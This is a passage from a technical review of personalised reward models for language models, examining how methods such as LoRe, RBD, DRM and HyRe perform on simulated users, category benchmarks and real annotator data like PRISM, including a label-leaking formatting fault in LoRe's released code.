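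Bose and colleagues varied the disagreement differently, using PersonalLLM, which contains about 10,400 prompts with eight answers each. Ten existing reward models have scored every answer, and each simulated user is a weighted average of the ten models' scores. The weights are non-negative, sum to one, and are drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how evenly they are spread. Each of the 1,000 new users supplied nine comparisons, and the test used 1,000 new prompts.

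The variance of each weight between users is 0.09/(10α + 1). Setting it beside the results makes the pattern easier to see.

| Label in the paper | α | Variance of each weight | Shared model | LoRe | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very diverse | 0.001 | 0.089 | 86.4% | 93.3% | 6.9 |
| Moderately diverse | 0.01 | 0.082 | 87.2% | 93.6% | 6.4 |
| Near uniform | 0.1 | 0.045 | 93.1% | 96.1% | 3.0 |

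The gain is nearly proportional to the variance. The first two populations have almost the same variance, which explains their similar results. The label "near uniform" is misleading, because a typical user in that population gives most of the weight to one or two reward models. Users who really were almost alike would presumably show a much smaller gain.

LoRe needed only nine comparisons here, partly because the task suits it. The simulated users' weights are non-negative and sum to one, as LoRe assumes, so this restriction does not limit it here. No user wants the opposite of what another wants, and the ten reward models agree often enough for a shared model to reach 86%. For each prompt, Bose and colleagues also kept only the user's highest- and lowest-scoring answers of the eight, which makes the choice as clear as possible.

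The exact figures are in some doubt. Eldagla and colleagues, who corresponded with LoRe's developers, say the formatting fault in the released code affected published LoRe accuracies. They investigated the fault with recorded human choices, so it's unclear whether it also affected the PersonalLLM results.

Barreto and colleagues used reward models more directly, treating each one as a single user. They took eight public reward models for the UltraFeedback prompts and the ten in PersonalLLM. They trained on all but one and adapted to the one left out using 50 comparisons. The adaptive model matched or clearly beat the shared model in most cases. This result is more convincing than the one based on vowels and adjectives because nobody designed these users' preferences.

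However, the choice of test pairs made the task harder for the shared model. Since reward models tend to agree, Barreto and colleagues discarded every pair on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority. With eight reward models, this leaves only splits of five to three and four to four. In a four-to-four split, the other seven models favour, by four to three, the answer that the left-out model rejected, so a shared model that had learned their majority view perfectly would get all of these pairs wrong. On the five-to-three splits, it would be right 62.5% of the time, averaged over the eight models. The test fairly measures how well the coefficients handle contested pairs, but it exaggerates their benefit for an ordinary mix of pairs.

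Barreto and colleagues expect the advantage to be greater with real people than with reward models, because each reward model averages over many people and smooths out their differences. That is plausible, but people, unlike reward models, don't always judge the same responses the same way, which could reduce the advantage.

### Users who want opposite things

Eldagla and colleagues designed a population for which a shared reward is almost useless. Each of the 60 personas likes a few of ten concepts and dislikes a few others. A language model wrote 20 answers to each of 60 prompts, one for the high end and one for the low end of each concept, and all the personas judged answers from this common pool. If each persona had judged answers written for it, a single direction could have succeeded by detecting answers written to please someone.

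Personas disagreed about which answer was better in 37% of the distinct pairs. On one split of the data, the original reward model got 48% of held-out choices right, a single direction fitted to everyone got 52%, and a direction fitted to the persona's own choices got 91%. The true directions scored 100% by construction, so the 9% that the persona's fitted direction got wrong is due to estimation error, not noise in the choices.

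This population also shows how much LoRe's ban on negative weights can matter. With K = 1, LoRe scored 51% and RBD 89%. LoRe caught up at K = 2, as expected if its two directions were roughly opposite.

The 89% also implies that most of the personas' disagreement on these answers is between two opposing groups. Although the personas weigh ten concepts in different combinations, a single direction, with its sign chosen for each persona, predicts almost as many choices as the personas' own directions.

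That would help to explain why RBD is poor at telling individuals apart. Eldagla and colleagues checked whether each fitted direction was closer to the persona's own true direction than to anyone else's. RBD passed this test more often than LoRe and far more often than expected by chance, but about half of its fitted directions were still closer to another persona's. Two people in the same camp make mostly the same choices, so a model can predict both well without distinguishing between them. This hardly matters for choosing between answers, but it would be a mistake to read such coefficients as a description of the person.

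The personas' own choices helped to train the basis, so they weren't new users. They also supplied plenty of data, with 240 comparisons each, including the held-out ones. The experiment confirms that RBD can find opposing tastes, but it doesn't measure how few comparisons a new user needs.

A second test used much less data, with only 15 comparisons per person. Eldagla and colleagues took real embedding differences from PRISM, removed any existing preference along a chosen direction, and added an artificial one, so that half the users favoured the direction and half favoured its opposite. Accuracy rose from 54% without the artificial preference to 83% with it, and RBD then put 99% of users in the right group.

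The artificial signal was very strong, however. It lay along one direction and was half as long as the median real embedding difference. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector's typical component along a random direction is 1/64 of its length, so the signal was about 32 times as large as an ordinary difference's component along that direction. The only other strength with reported results was eight times greater. Fifteen comparisons are clearly enough to detect a split this obvious. Eldagla and colleagues accept that the test doesn't rule out weaker preferences. This matters for interpreting their failure to find any benefit from personal coefficients in real data.

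### How real users would differ

Nearly all these simulated users are perfectly consistent. The users in the 13-property experiment follow a formula, LoRe's users choose between the best and worst of eight answers, and Eldagla and colleagues dropped pairs on which a persona was nearly indifferent. GPT-4o's role-play is less predictable, but its choices don't include the mistakes people make when they are bored or careless.

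If a real user with 13 tastes goes against them at random in one choice out of five, the signal in the average projection falls to 60% of its former size while the noise stays about the same. Learning the user's tastes equally well then takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many comparisons, so about 28 would be needed instead of ten. The benefit of personalising is also harder to measure, because the held-out choices contain mistakes at the same rate. Accuracies of 70.5% for the personalised model and 62.6% for the shared model would fall to 62.3% and 57.6%, even if both models were exactly as good as before.

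The simulated preferences also have the structure the methods assume. Except in the role-play, each user's reward is a weighted sum of a few qualities, with the same weights for every prompt. A real person may want a short answer to a factual question and a long one to a request for advice. A basis function that depends on the prompt could represent this, but only if enough training raters shared that preference. Otherwise, the regression would fit a moderate preference for length that suits neither kind of prompt.

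Finally, the experimenters decided how often users would disagree. Eldagla and colleagues rejected personas that were too similar to each other, and Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o write the two answers in each pair to suit different tastes. To simulate the PRISM participants, they selected controversial prompts and had a language model rewrite one answer in each pair for a randomly chosen participant. These choices make sense for testing whether a method works, but they affect the size of the gain. For example, if personal coefficients add 20 points on contested pairs and nothing on the rest, a user gains 4 points overall when one pair in five is contested.

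## Tests that treat benchmark categories as users

Luo and colleagues tested DRM on benchmarks that sort comparisons into categories, such as humour or safety, treating each category as one user instead of using real or simulated users. They used a few comparisons from each category as the adaptation set and measured the fitted reward's accuracy on that category. Lee and colleagues tested HyRe in much the same way. With five comparisons, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 71% to 90%, but the meaning of such gains depends on how each benchmark was built.

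### Two kinds of benchmark

The first benchmark is the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) test, which Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. GPT-4 Turbo wrote two good answers to each prompt, together with two criteria that favour different answers. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion is the use of verified facts about nutrition and history, and the other is discussion of the economic impact on the food industry. The criteria come from 40 categories. People who were given the criterion agreed with the intended choice in 97 of 100 checks. Models that weren't given it scored about 50%, because every pair appears twice, with a different answer preferred each time.

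Luo and colleagues used five of the categories, each with at least 80 or so comparisons: user-friendliness, storytelling, linguistic creativity, scientific rigour and humour.

The second benchmark, *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), has 2,985 comparisons in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. In each comparison, one answer is better for a reason people can check, such as a bug in the other answer's code. Lambert and colleagues say a good reward model should pick the better answer every time. Reasonable users shouldn't disagree about these pairs, so the between-user variance is close to zero by design. A gain on RewardBench therefore mostly means that adaptation corrected the shared model's mistakes, whereas a gain on RPR can reflect a difference in taste.

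### DRM's results

Luo and colleagues gave DRM five comparisons from each RPR category and 15 from each RewardBench category. They used 100 heads and repeated each test with 20 randomly drawn adaptation sets. The baseline is an ordinary single reward head trained on the same 550,000 comparisons used to derive DRM's directions. The table also includes two controls that replace DRM's directions with random ones.

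| Test and network | Single head | Random heads (uniform) | Random heads (Gaussian) | DRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPR, Gemma-2B | 71.4% | 84.8% ± 2.4 | 77.1% ± 2.2 | 90.0% ± 1.7 |
| RPR, Llama3-8B | 84.4% | 82.3% ± 4.1 | 87.5% ± 2.8 | 93.1% ± 1.6 |
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 73.3% | 78.7% ± 0.9 | 78.6% ± 0.8 | 81.4% ± 1.3 |
| RewardBench, Llama3-8B | 87.1% | 85.7% ± 2.3 | 86.8% ± 2.4 | 88.5% ± 1.2 |

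The ± figures are standard deviations over the 20 adaptation sets. They understate how much a single user's result depends on the adaptation set, because averaging over categories cancels some of the variation. With Gemma-2B, the standard deviation was 1.7 points for humour but 6.2 points for user-friendliness.

On RPR, DRM helped more where the single head was less accurate. With Gemma-2B, accuracy rose from 69% to 97.5% on humour and from 51% to 79% on user-friendliness, but only from 88% to 91% on scientific rigour.

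The 1.4-point gain on RewardBench with Llama3-8B comes entirely from Chat Hard, where accuracy rose from 68.4% to 75.5%, while accuracy in the other three categories fell slightly. About 70% of Chat Hard consists of pairs designed to fool automatic judges, typically with a worse answer that looks polished but doesn't do what the prompt asked. Gemma-2B's single head scored 46.7% on Chat Hard, below chance. Fifteen comparisons may be enough to show that the polished answer usually loses in this category, but it would be a mistake to apply that pattern to ordinary questions.

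The RewardBench baseline for Gemma-2B is also fairly weak. GRM-Gemma-2B, a public reward model of about the same size, scored 84.5% without adaptation in Lee and colleagues' tests, higher than DRM's 81.4% with adaptation. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't test the coefficients, but it suggests that a better shared reward could have achieved the same improvement.

On RPR, the choice of categories gave the single head an advantage. Each comparison has a mirror image, in which another criterion favours the other answer. A shared head that is right on 84% of the comparisons must be wrong on 84% of their mirror images. The single head could have scored so highly only if at least two-thirds of those mirror images belong to categories that Luo and colleagues left out. The test therefore omits most of the "users" whom a shared model serves worst, and DRM might have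 helped them more.

The five categories also represent fewer than five distinct tastes. The weights that DRM fitted for storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with those for humour and for linguistic creativity. Coefficients fitted to storytelling might therefore predict the humour choices nearly as well as those fitted to humour. Luo and colleagues don't report testing this, so it isn't clear how much of the gain is specific to each category.

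### Principal components or any varied directions?

A random direction contains no information about preferences, so if random heads beat the single head, the improvement must come from reweighting them. With Gemma-2B, the uniform random heads gained 13.4 points on RPR, compared with 18.6 for DRM, and 5.4 points on RewardBench, compared with 8.1 for DRM. With Llama3-8B, they did worse than the single head on both tests.

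The Gaussian heads performed differently on RPR, achieving only 5.7 points of the gain with Gemma-2B but beating the single head by 3.1 points with Llama3-8B. This is strange because the two kinds of random head should be almost equivalent. Luo and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1. In 2,048 dimensions, such a vector points in an essentially random direction whether its components come from a uniform or a Gaussian distribution, if the distribution is centred on zero. Either the results depend heavily on which 100 random heads were drawn, or the uniform distribution wasn't centred on zero and the heads had a direction in common. The ± figures can't be used to tell which, because they cover only the choice of adaptation set.

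By a rough estimate that averages the two controls, reweighting random directions accounts for about half of the gain on RPR and two-thirds of the gain on RewardBench with Gemma-2B. With Llama3-8B, it accounts for almost none of the gain, so nearly all of the improvement depends on using principal components.

Random directions can work because DRM's rule adds up the directions roughly in proportion to the user's mean projection on each. With random directions, the sum is a noisy approximation of the user's average embedding difference. Principal components probably approximate it better, because they cover the dimensions in which answers differ most. DRM also pairs each direction with its opposite, so the two cancel out where the user shows no preference. The random baseline appears from its description to have used 100 independent heads, which wouldn't cancel in this way. Fifty random directions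 and their opposites would have been a fairer control.

An even simpler control would drop the basis and use the average embedding difference of the five comparisons as the reward direction. If that matched DRM, the principal components would be unnecessary. Luo and colleagues don't report this test.

They did repeat the experiment with Gemma-2-9B-it, an ordinary language model that nobody had trained as a reward model.

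| Test | Single head | Random heads (uniform) | DRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |
| RewardBench | 75.9% | 77.0% | 83.0% |

The paper's text reports that DRM beat the single head by 26% on RPR and 7.8% on RewardBench, but those are its relative gains over the random heads. Its gains over the single head are 5.0 and 7.1 percentage points. The random heads did particularly badly on RPR here, probably because preference training hadn't shaped this model's embedding.

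### How many comparisons and how many heads

Luo and colleagues also varied the size of the adaptation set and the number of heads. With three comparisons, results were unstable and fewer heads could do better. Performance levelled off at about 100 heads, and accuracy on RewardBench levelled off at about 15 comparisons. The pattern was similar for both reward models.

The levelling off at 15 comparisons may reflect DRM's rule more than the data. Once the mean projections are precise, further comparisons hardly change the coefficients, even if a regression could still learn from them.

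HyRe, which sums the loss instead of averaging it, kept improving for longer as examples were added. In one of Lee and colleagues' RewardBench experiments, accuracy rose from 84.4% with no examples to 87.0% with five, 88.0% with 20 and 88.8% with 40. Choosing the examples on which the weighted ensemble was least certain raised accuracy with 40 examples to 89.8%, but made no useful difference with five or fewer.

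### HyRe with one to five examples

Lee and colleagues describe HyRe's main test as covering 32 personalisation tasks, though many of them have little to do with personal taste:

- Five tasks come from Elix, a set of explanations written by GPT-4 for readers at five levels of education, from elementary school to expert.
- Ten are synthetic personas from a dataset called PERSONA. One of them is a one-year-old who loves to play with his food.
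- Two are the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic HH, a set of human judgements.
- The other 15 are RewardBench subsets, six of which ask for the correct version of a computer program over a buggy one, each in a different programming language.

The 100 heads, weighted equally, did worse on average than the reward model they were built on. Given one to five examples per task, HyRe overtook the best unadapted 2-billion-parameter model. Lee and colleagues report a 20% improvement in accuracy across the 32 tasks. Their listed gains for RewardBench and Anthropic HH are much smaller, so the largest gains presumably come from Elix and the personas.

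On Anthropic HH, adapting to harmlessness raised harmlessness accuracy from 50.9% with equal weights to 57.7%, and lowered helpfulness accuracy from 66.3% to 64.2%. This is evidence that the weights capture something specific to the target, rather than only improving the ensemble in general. Adapting to helpfulness raised helpfulness accuracy from 66.3% to 68.4%, only 0.4 points above the original reward model.

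The table gives HyRe's overall accuracy on RewardBench.

| Reward model | Original | Equal weights | 1 example | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 84.5% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 86.4% | 87.2% |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 88.4% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.7% | 95.0% |

With one labelled example per subset, HyRe scored almost two points below the original GRM-Gemma2-2B model, and with five it only matched the original. RewardBench has 23 subsets, so "10 examples" means about 230 labelled comparisons in total. Other models on the RewardBench leaderboard receive no labelled examples and no information about which subset a prompt comes from.

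The gains from ten examples shrink as the original model improves, from 2.7 points to 1.3 and then 1.0, as one would expect if adaptation mainly corrects mistakes. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average. This leaves more room for improvement, but to the extent that it also measures quality people agree on, a higher score wouldn't be evidence of personalisation.

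### One bad example and the choice of loss

HyRe's results above come from counting each head's mistakes. Lee and colleagues compared this with the logarithmic loss on three sets of safety comparisons.

| Set | Log loss, 1 example | Log loss, 10 examples | Mistakes, 1 example | Mistakes, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer | 62.5% | 62.3% | 60.8% | 71.3% |
| XSTest, should respond | 85.8% | 87.5% | 85.8% | 90.3% |
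| Refusals | 92.5% | 93.2% | 90.0% | 95.2% |

The logarithmic loss did as well or better with one example, but gained little from the next nine. Lee and colleagues blame the unbounded loss, which lets one mislabelled or unusual example dominate. But they didn't test this by deliberately mislabelling examples, and correct labels could cause the same pattern. If the heads produce large scores, a single comparison can put nearly all the weight on a few heads, leaving later examples with little effect. Lee and colleagues saw a similar plateau when they made the weights much more sensitive to the number of mistakes. Accuracy stayed at 92.9% from one example to 20, whereas it rose from 92.7% to 93.7% with the normal setting.

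DRM also uses the logarithmic loss, but it is less fragile because it averages the loss over comparisons. A loss of 10 on one comparison out of 15 reduces a head's weight only by about half.

### How a category differs from a person

Some of these categories require the system to learn only one thing. In a set of 100 comparisons where the right choice is to refuse an offensive request, Lee and colleagues found that the best head got every comparison right and the worst got every one wrong. Both heads separate refusals from compliant answers perfectly, but one scores refusals higher and the other scores compliant answers higher, so a single comparison is enough to choose between them. People's tastes are rarely so simple, so success with one example here is little evidence of how many a person would need to supply.

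The chosen answers in a category can also share features that have nothing to do with its name. For the maths problems in RewardBench, the better answers are reference solutions written by people and the worse ones are incorrect solutions from a language model. When Lee and colleagues adapted HyRe to a different subset, it got 72.6% of the maths comparisons right. This rose to 98.9% when one in ten of the adaptation examples came from maths. The reweighted heads were probably detecting the style of the human solutions, since a few examples can't have made the network much better at checking proofs. This shortcut isn't available on RPR, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote both answers, but a humour "user" still always chooses the answer written to be funny.

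Safety is a more realistic category because it contains conflicting demands. Refusing is the right choice in 490 of its comparisons, and helping is right in the other 250, where the prompt only sounds dangerous. No fixed preference for refusing suits both kinds of prompt. DRM, which fitted one set of coefficients to the whole category, gained 2.4 points with Gemma-2B and lost 0.6 with Llama3-8B. HyRe avoided the conflict by adapting to each subset separately. An assistant would receive both kinds of prompt from the same person, with no label to indicate which coefficients to use.

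Pitis and colleagues ran a test closer to adapting to a person. They wrote five user profiles with GPT-4 Turbo and had it choose answers to the whole range of RPR prompts as each user would. GPT-4 Turbo then inferred a profile from a small sample of those choices, and a separate reward model used that profile to predict the rest. Average accuracy was 53% with no profile, 64% with a profile inferred from two choices, 70% from eight, 76% from 32, and 80% with the true profile. The method differs from DRM's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a taste that applies across many subjects takes more examples to learn than a preference for humour. These users were also simulated. With real annotators, Eldagla and colleagues found that fitting coefficients to five comparisons lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points.

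## Recorded choices of real annotators

Three public datasets record who made each choice, so a researcher can fit coefficients to some of a real person's comparisons and test them on the rest. LoRe reported an early gain of ten points of accuracy from about four comparisons per person, but a fault in its released code makes that figure doubtful. Later papers report gains of at most two points over a shared model.

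### Three datasets

| Dataset | People | Comparisons per person | Overlap between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TLDR | 40 workers after filtering | About 4,000 | Not used; each worker's comparisons are sampled separately |
| PRISM | 1,500 participants | Roughly 8 to 20 in most studies | Almost none, because participants wrote their own prompts |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | Median of 225 in a sample of 200 English-language users | At least 10 people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers |

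In Reddit TLDR, a worker reads a Reddit post and picks the better of two summaries. Bose and colleagues kept the workers with at least 50 comparisons, which left 40, and used 20 as training raters and 20 as new users. The dataset has plenty of comparisons but few people, and repeating the experiment with new random splits only regroups the same 40 workers. Taste probably also matters less in judging a summary than in judging a conversation.

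PRISM has many participants but few comparisons from each. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked participants to start six conversations, some about their values or controversial subjects. Up to four language models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The best-rated model then wrote both answers in every later turn, and these answers were more alike and received closer scores than the opening ones.

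Kirk and colleagues also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so that length wouldn't sway the ratings. As a result, a preference for long or short answers, which is one of the easiest to learn, can hardly appear in the data.

Researchers turn PRISM's ratings into comparisons in different ways. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, the paper that introduced VRF, pairs the best and worst answers in each turn, which gives a new user 9.6 comparisons on average for adaptation. Bose and colleagues report 3.87. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses every pair within a turn except those with nearly equal ratings, and *EXACT* (2026) counts about 19.5 comparisons per person in total. So n is a poor measure of how much work a participant did. Four ratings can produce six comparisons, but these aren't independent judgements.

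Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that people can't reveal different tastes if all the answers they see are alike. When they sampled sets of four answers to everyday prompts from one model, only 15% of the sets included an answer that leaned towards traditional values. Asking the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" in one go raised this to 60%. They used this approach to collect the 233,319 comparisons in their Community Alignment dataset.

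### LoRe's published results

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with an off-the-shelf reward model and with a single direction fitted to all the training raters' comparisons. The table gives accuracy for new users.

| Dataset | Comparisons per training rater | Comparisons per new user | Off-the-shelf model | Shared direction | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | 100 | 50 | 57.3% | 60.0% | 66.2% |
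| TLDR | 150 | 50 | 57.3% | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | About 4 | About 4 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 71.0% |

On TLDR, LoRe's advantage fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each rater supplied 50 more comparisons, almost entirely because the shared direction improved. Bose and colleagues fitted that direction's 4,096 weights to only 2,000 or 3,000 comparisons in total, although the training half of the data contained about 40,000 from the same 20 raters. Limiting the data is a fair way to imitate a small company's position, but it makes the shared model easy to beat.

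The PRISM result, a gain of ten points from four comparisons, is harder to believe. In the theoretical example with eight directions, ten comparisons gained eleven points only when people differed greatly on all eight (τ = 1, where τ is the standard deviation of users' coefficients). People would have to differ even more for four comparisons to gain ten points.

### The formatting fault

Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's public code as a baseline for RBD and found that it mistakenly stored rejected answers as lists. If the rejected answer was "Take the bus", the network received ['Take the bus'], while it received the chosen answer as plain text.

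The brackets and quotation marks identified the rejected answer in every comparison, including the held-out ones, and LoRe's held-out accuracy was about 98%. Eldagla and colleagues put both answers in the same format and removed the 151 conversation turns, out of 12,999, that had no rejected answer. Accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than that of the off-the-shelf reward model.

These two figures appear without a dataset name, but they are almost certainly for PRISM. The off-the-shelf model scores 59.0% on PRISM and about 64% on Community Alignment, and Eldagla and colleagues had to recompute their PRISM embeddings because of the fault.

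They found a second mistake in the same code. LoRe can pull its basis towards the original reward model's direction, but the code loaded the network without its reward head and used a column from an internal layer as that direction. This may also have affected the off-the-shelf baseline in LoRe's published tables. That baseline scored 57.3% on TLDR, while Cai and colleagues measured 62.6% for what appears to be the same reward model.

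#### Which published figures are affected

Eldagla and colleagues report, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers, that the formatting fault affected the published accuracies, though it's unclear by how much. The published figure for PRISM is 71.0%, far below 98%. The shared direction should also have learned to detect the brackets if it was trained on the same embeddings, yet it scored only 61.0%. The released code probably differs from the code behind the published table.

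Reruns by other groups are a better guide than the published ten-point gain. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues got 63.1% for LoRe and 64.2% for a shared model. The VRF paper reports 59.7% for LoRe and 60.2% for a shared model. Neither found any advantage for LoRe, so the published gain shouldn't count as evidence that four comparisons are enough.

LoRe's published accuracies on TLDR look more reliable, but most of its original gain there seems to have come from a weak baseline. Eldagla and colleagues don't discuss TLDR, and Cai and colleagues got slightly higher accuracies for LoRe than the published ones, at 68.6% and 68.8%. But their shared model scored 67.8% and 68.2%, so LoRe's gain was only 0.8 and 0.6 points.

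Later papers don't appear to have inherited the fault. Cai and colleagues' released code has its own preprocessing scripts, and its worked example stores both answers as plain text. The accuracies are more convincing evidence, because an ordinary shared model should score close to 100% with the brackets in place, but the shared models in these two papers score between 59% and 68%. The fault could still mislead anyone who copies LoRe's published PRISM figure instead of rerunning the method.

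### No gain over the population direction

Eldagla and colleagues then compared the full RBD model with its population direction alone to measure how much of the model's accuracy comes from the personal part.

For the main test, they took 200 English-language users of Community Alignment with at least 50 comparisons each. They computed embeddings with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model. They set aside 20% of the conversation turns for validation and 20% for testing, and fitted RBD and the corrected LoRe with K between 1 and 20, using five random seeds.

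The off-the-shelf model predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices. With K of 5 or more, RBD scored about 67% and LoRe about 61%. LoRe had reached 99.5% on its training comparisons, so it had largely memorised them. RBD's three-point gain over the off-the-shelf model came entirely from the population direction. The personal terms lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, with a spread of 0.19 points across the fits.

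To test new users, they learned the basis and the population direction from 140 people and fitted only the deviations of the other 60.

| Comparisons from the new user | Population direction | Adapted coefficients | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adaptation never beat the population direction. With five comparisons it scored 1.2 points lower, but that difference is about the same size as its margin of error, which comes from only three seeds, so the loss may not be real. Even with 50 comparisons there was no sign of a gain.

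The comparisons may also contain less information than the same number of independent choices would. If each one pairs the chosen answer with one of three rejected answers from the same turn, five comparisons come from only about two choices.

#### Checks on the null result

Eldagla and colleagues tried nine penalty strengths in RBD, including zero, and the personal terms made no measurable difference with any of them. An overly strong penalty that suppressed real differences is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The personal terms also didn't help the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250, when each group was examined separately.

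Another check swapped directions between users. If the coefficients capture individual taste, a person's own direction should predict their choices better than a stranger's does. The difference was about 40 points for the simulated personas and approximately zero on both PRISM and Community Alignment.

The test with an artificial preference planted in PRISM also checked whether the method could find a strong taste. With the planted preference, personal directions predicted 88% of held-out choices, while a single global direction predicted 57%. Without it, personal directions predicted 54% and the global direction 57%, so the real choices contained no personal taste of comparable strength.

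Eldagla and colleagues used two datasets, the embeddings of one reward model, and only linear directions. They don't rule out weaker preferences or preferences encoded in some other way.

#### How weak a taste the test could miss

The median user in Community Alignment has about 135 training comparisons. The theoretical threshold of 4/τ² comparisons suggests that this should be enough to use a taste with τ as low as 0.17, if the basis already contains the right direction. Finding that direction is harder than fitting a coefficient on it.

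A rough estimate for finding it comes from a standard result on noisy covariance matrices. If users differ along one unknown direction among d, and each of m users supplies N comparisons, the direction starts to stand out from the noise when

τ² > (4/N) √(d/m).

With d = 4,096, m = 200 and N = 135, τ has to exceed about 0.37. For PRISM, with 1,029 people and about 15 comparisons each, it has to exceed about 0.73. The estimate treats all 4,096 dimensions as equally variable, which makes it too pessimistic, and all comparisons as independent, which makes it too optimistic.

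Modelling a taste just below the detection threshold for Community Alignment would raise accuracy by about one point, and several such tastes could be present in the data. The null result is good evidence against large, simple differences between these users, but much weaker evidence against a handful of small ones. On PRISM, even moderate differences could go unnoticed.

### Small gains in two other papers

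MRM and VRF both beat a shared model on real annotators' choices. The table gives results for new users. The MRM figures are for the version that uses the same embeddings as the shared model.

| Method and dataset | Comparisons per new user | Shared model | Personalised model | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRM, PRISM | Half of about 6 conversations | 64.2% | 64.9% | 0.7 |
| MRM, TLDR (100 per rater) | 50 | 67.8% | 69.0% | 1.2 |
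| MRM, TLDR (150 per rater) | 50 | 68.2% | 69.5% | 1.3 |
| VRF, PRISM | 9.6 on average | 60.2% | 61.6% | 1.4 |
| VRF, TLDR (150 per rater) | 50 | 60.4% | 62.4% | 2.0 |

Cai and colleagues' headline figures are slightly higher, at 65.2% on PRISM and up to 69.8% on TLDR, but those runs use embeddings from a newer version of the reward model, which is better even without adaptation. On TLDR, the newer off-the-shelf model beats the older one by 1.9 points, which is more than MRM's whole gain over the shared model.

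MRM's gains are probably not luck, since they are averages over 20 random splits whose results typically varied by a point or less. They are also about as large as the theory predicts for people who differ only slightly. In the example with τ = 0.3 on eight directions, ten comparisons added about one point and fifty added about three. MRM's gain on PRISM is close to the one-point gain, and its gain on TLDR is less than half the three-point gain.

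It's less clear that the gains come from the users' own comparisons, because meta-learning may also improve the shared reward. The natural control would be to test the trained MRM model before its gradient step, as RBD does by setting the deviations to zero, but Cai and colleagues don't report this in their main results. They do find that accuracy rises as a new user supplies more comparisons, which suggests that at least part of the gain is personal.

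VRF has a similar problem. Its loss gives less weight to pairs on which the user's base functions disagree. With the ordinary loss instead, its accuracy for new PRISM users fell from 61.6% to 58.1%, two points below the shared model. Personal coefficients alone therefore weren't enough to beat the shared model, and VRF's loss may have helped mainly by preventing overfitting. VRF's lead over the best rival method on PRISM was also largest when a user supplied only one comparison, which is too little to show much about that user's preferences.

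#### How good is the shared model?

A gain of one or two points means little if a better shared model could also provide it. On PRISM, Eldagla and colleagues got 57.6% with a single direction fitted by logistic regression, while RBD's population direction scored 63.3%, even though both give everyone the same reward. A personalised method could appear to gain almost six points just because its baseline was badly fitted.

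*PEBS* (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on about 21,000 PRISM comparisons to produce one shared reward model. This model predicted 64.0% of the choices of people who were not in its training data. Cai and colleagues' shared model scored 64.2%. VRF's personalised model scored lower than both, at 61.6%.

VRF scores lower partly because its network is smaller, with 0.6 billion parameters, but a version with 8 billion still scored only 61.2% for new users. The studies select test pairs differently, so a gap of two or three points between papers isn't conclusive. If anything, VRF's pairs should be easier, because they contrast the best and worst answers in each turn. VRF improves on its own baseline but may not beat the best shared model a developer could train from the same data.

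### Why the personal part adds so little

A shortage of comparisons per user is a good explanation for the PRISM results. A typical participant leaves about ten comparisons for adaptation, and many are between two similar answers from one model. The explanation fits Community Alignment much less well, because users with more than 200 comparisons gained nothing there. In that case, 200 users may be too few to reveal the directions on which they differ.

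Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that rating answers with a slider is demanding and makes one person's scores less consistent. But this noise can't be the full explanation, because the population direction still improved on the off-the-shelf model by three or four points. The choices therefore contain a usable signal, and most of what the models can find is shared across annotators.

**Little variance between users.** Cai and colleagues' results for their worst-served users offer an indirect test of how much users vary. On PRISM, MRM's accuracy was 37.9% for the worst tenth of new users, 43.9% for the worst fifth and 53.2% for the worst half. Cai and colleagues treat these users' preferences as hard to learn, perhaps because their tastes are unusual.

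However, chance alone would produce almost the same figures. Suppose the model were 65% accurate for everybody, and each person had ten held-out comparisons, about as many turns as there are in three PRISM conversations. The worst tenth would then score about 38%, the worst fifth 44% and the worst half 53%. If many participants had tastes far from the average, the spread should be wider than this. The match suggests that the model is about equally accurate for everybody, as it would be if their tastes differed little in the ways it can represent.

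In PRISM's opening survey, nearly everyone agreed that answers should be factual and helpful, but opinions varied widely on qualities such as creativity and reflecting the user's values. These stated preferences were only weakly related to the reasons people later gave for choosing a model. For example, a person may sincerely say that creativity matters to them and still mostly choose the more accurate answer.

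Zhang and colleagues found more direct evidence that people differ. They showed 15,000 people answers selected to express opposing values, and the choices varied widely within every country. Part of that variation is chance, since each person saw only about seven prompts for each dimension of values. If everyone had chosen at random, the standard deviation would still have been about 0.15 on their scale from 0 to 1.

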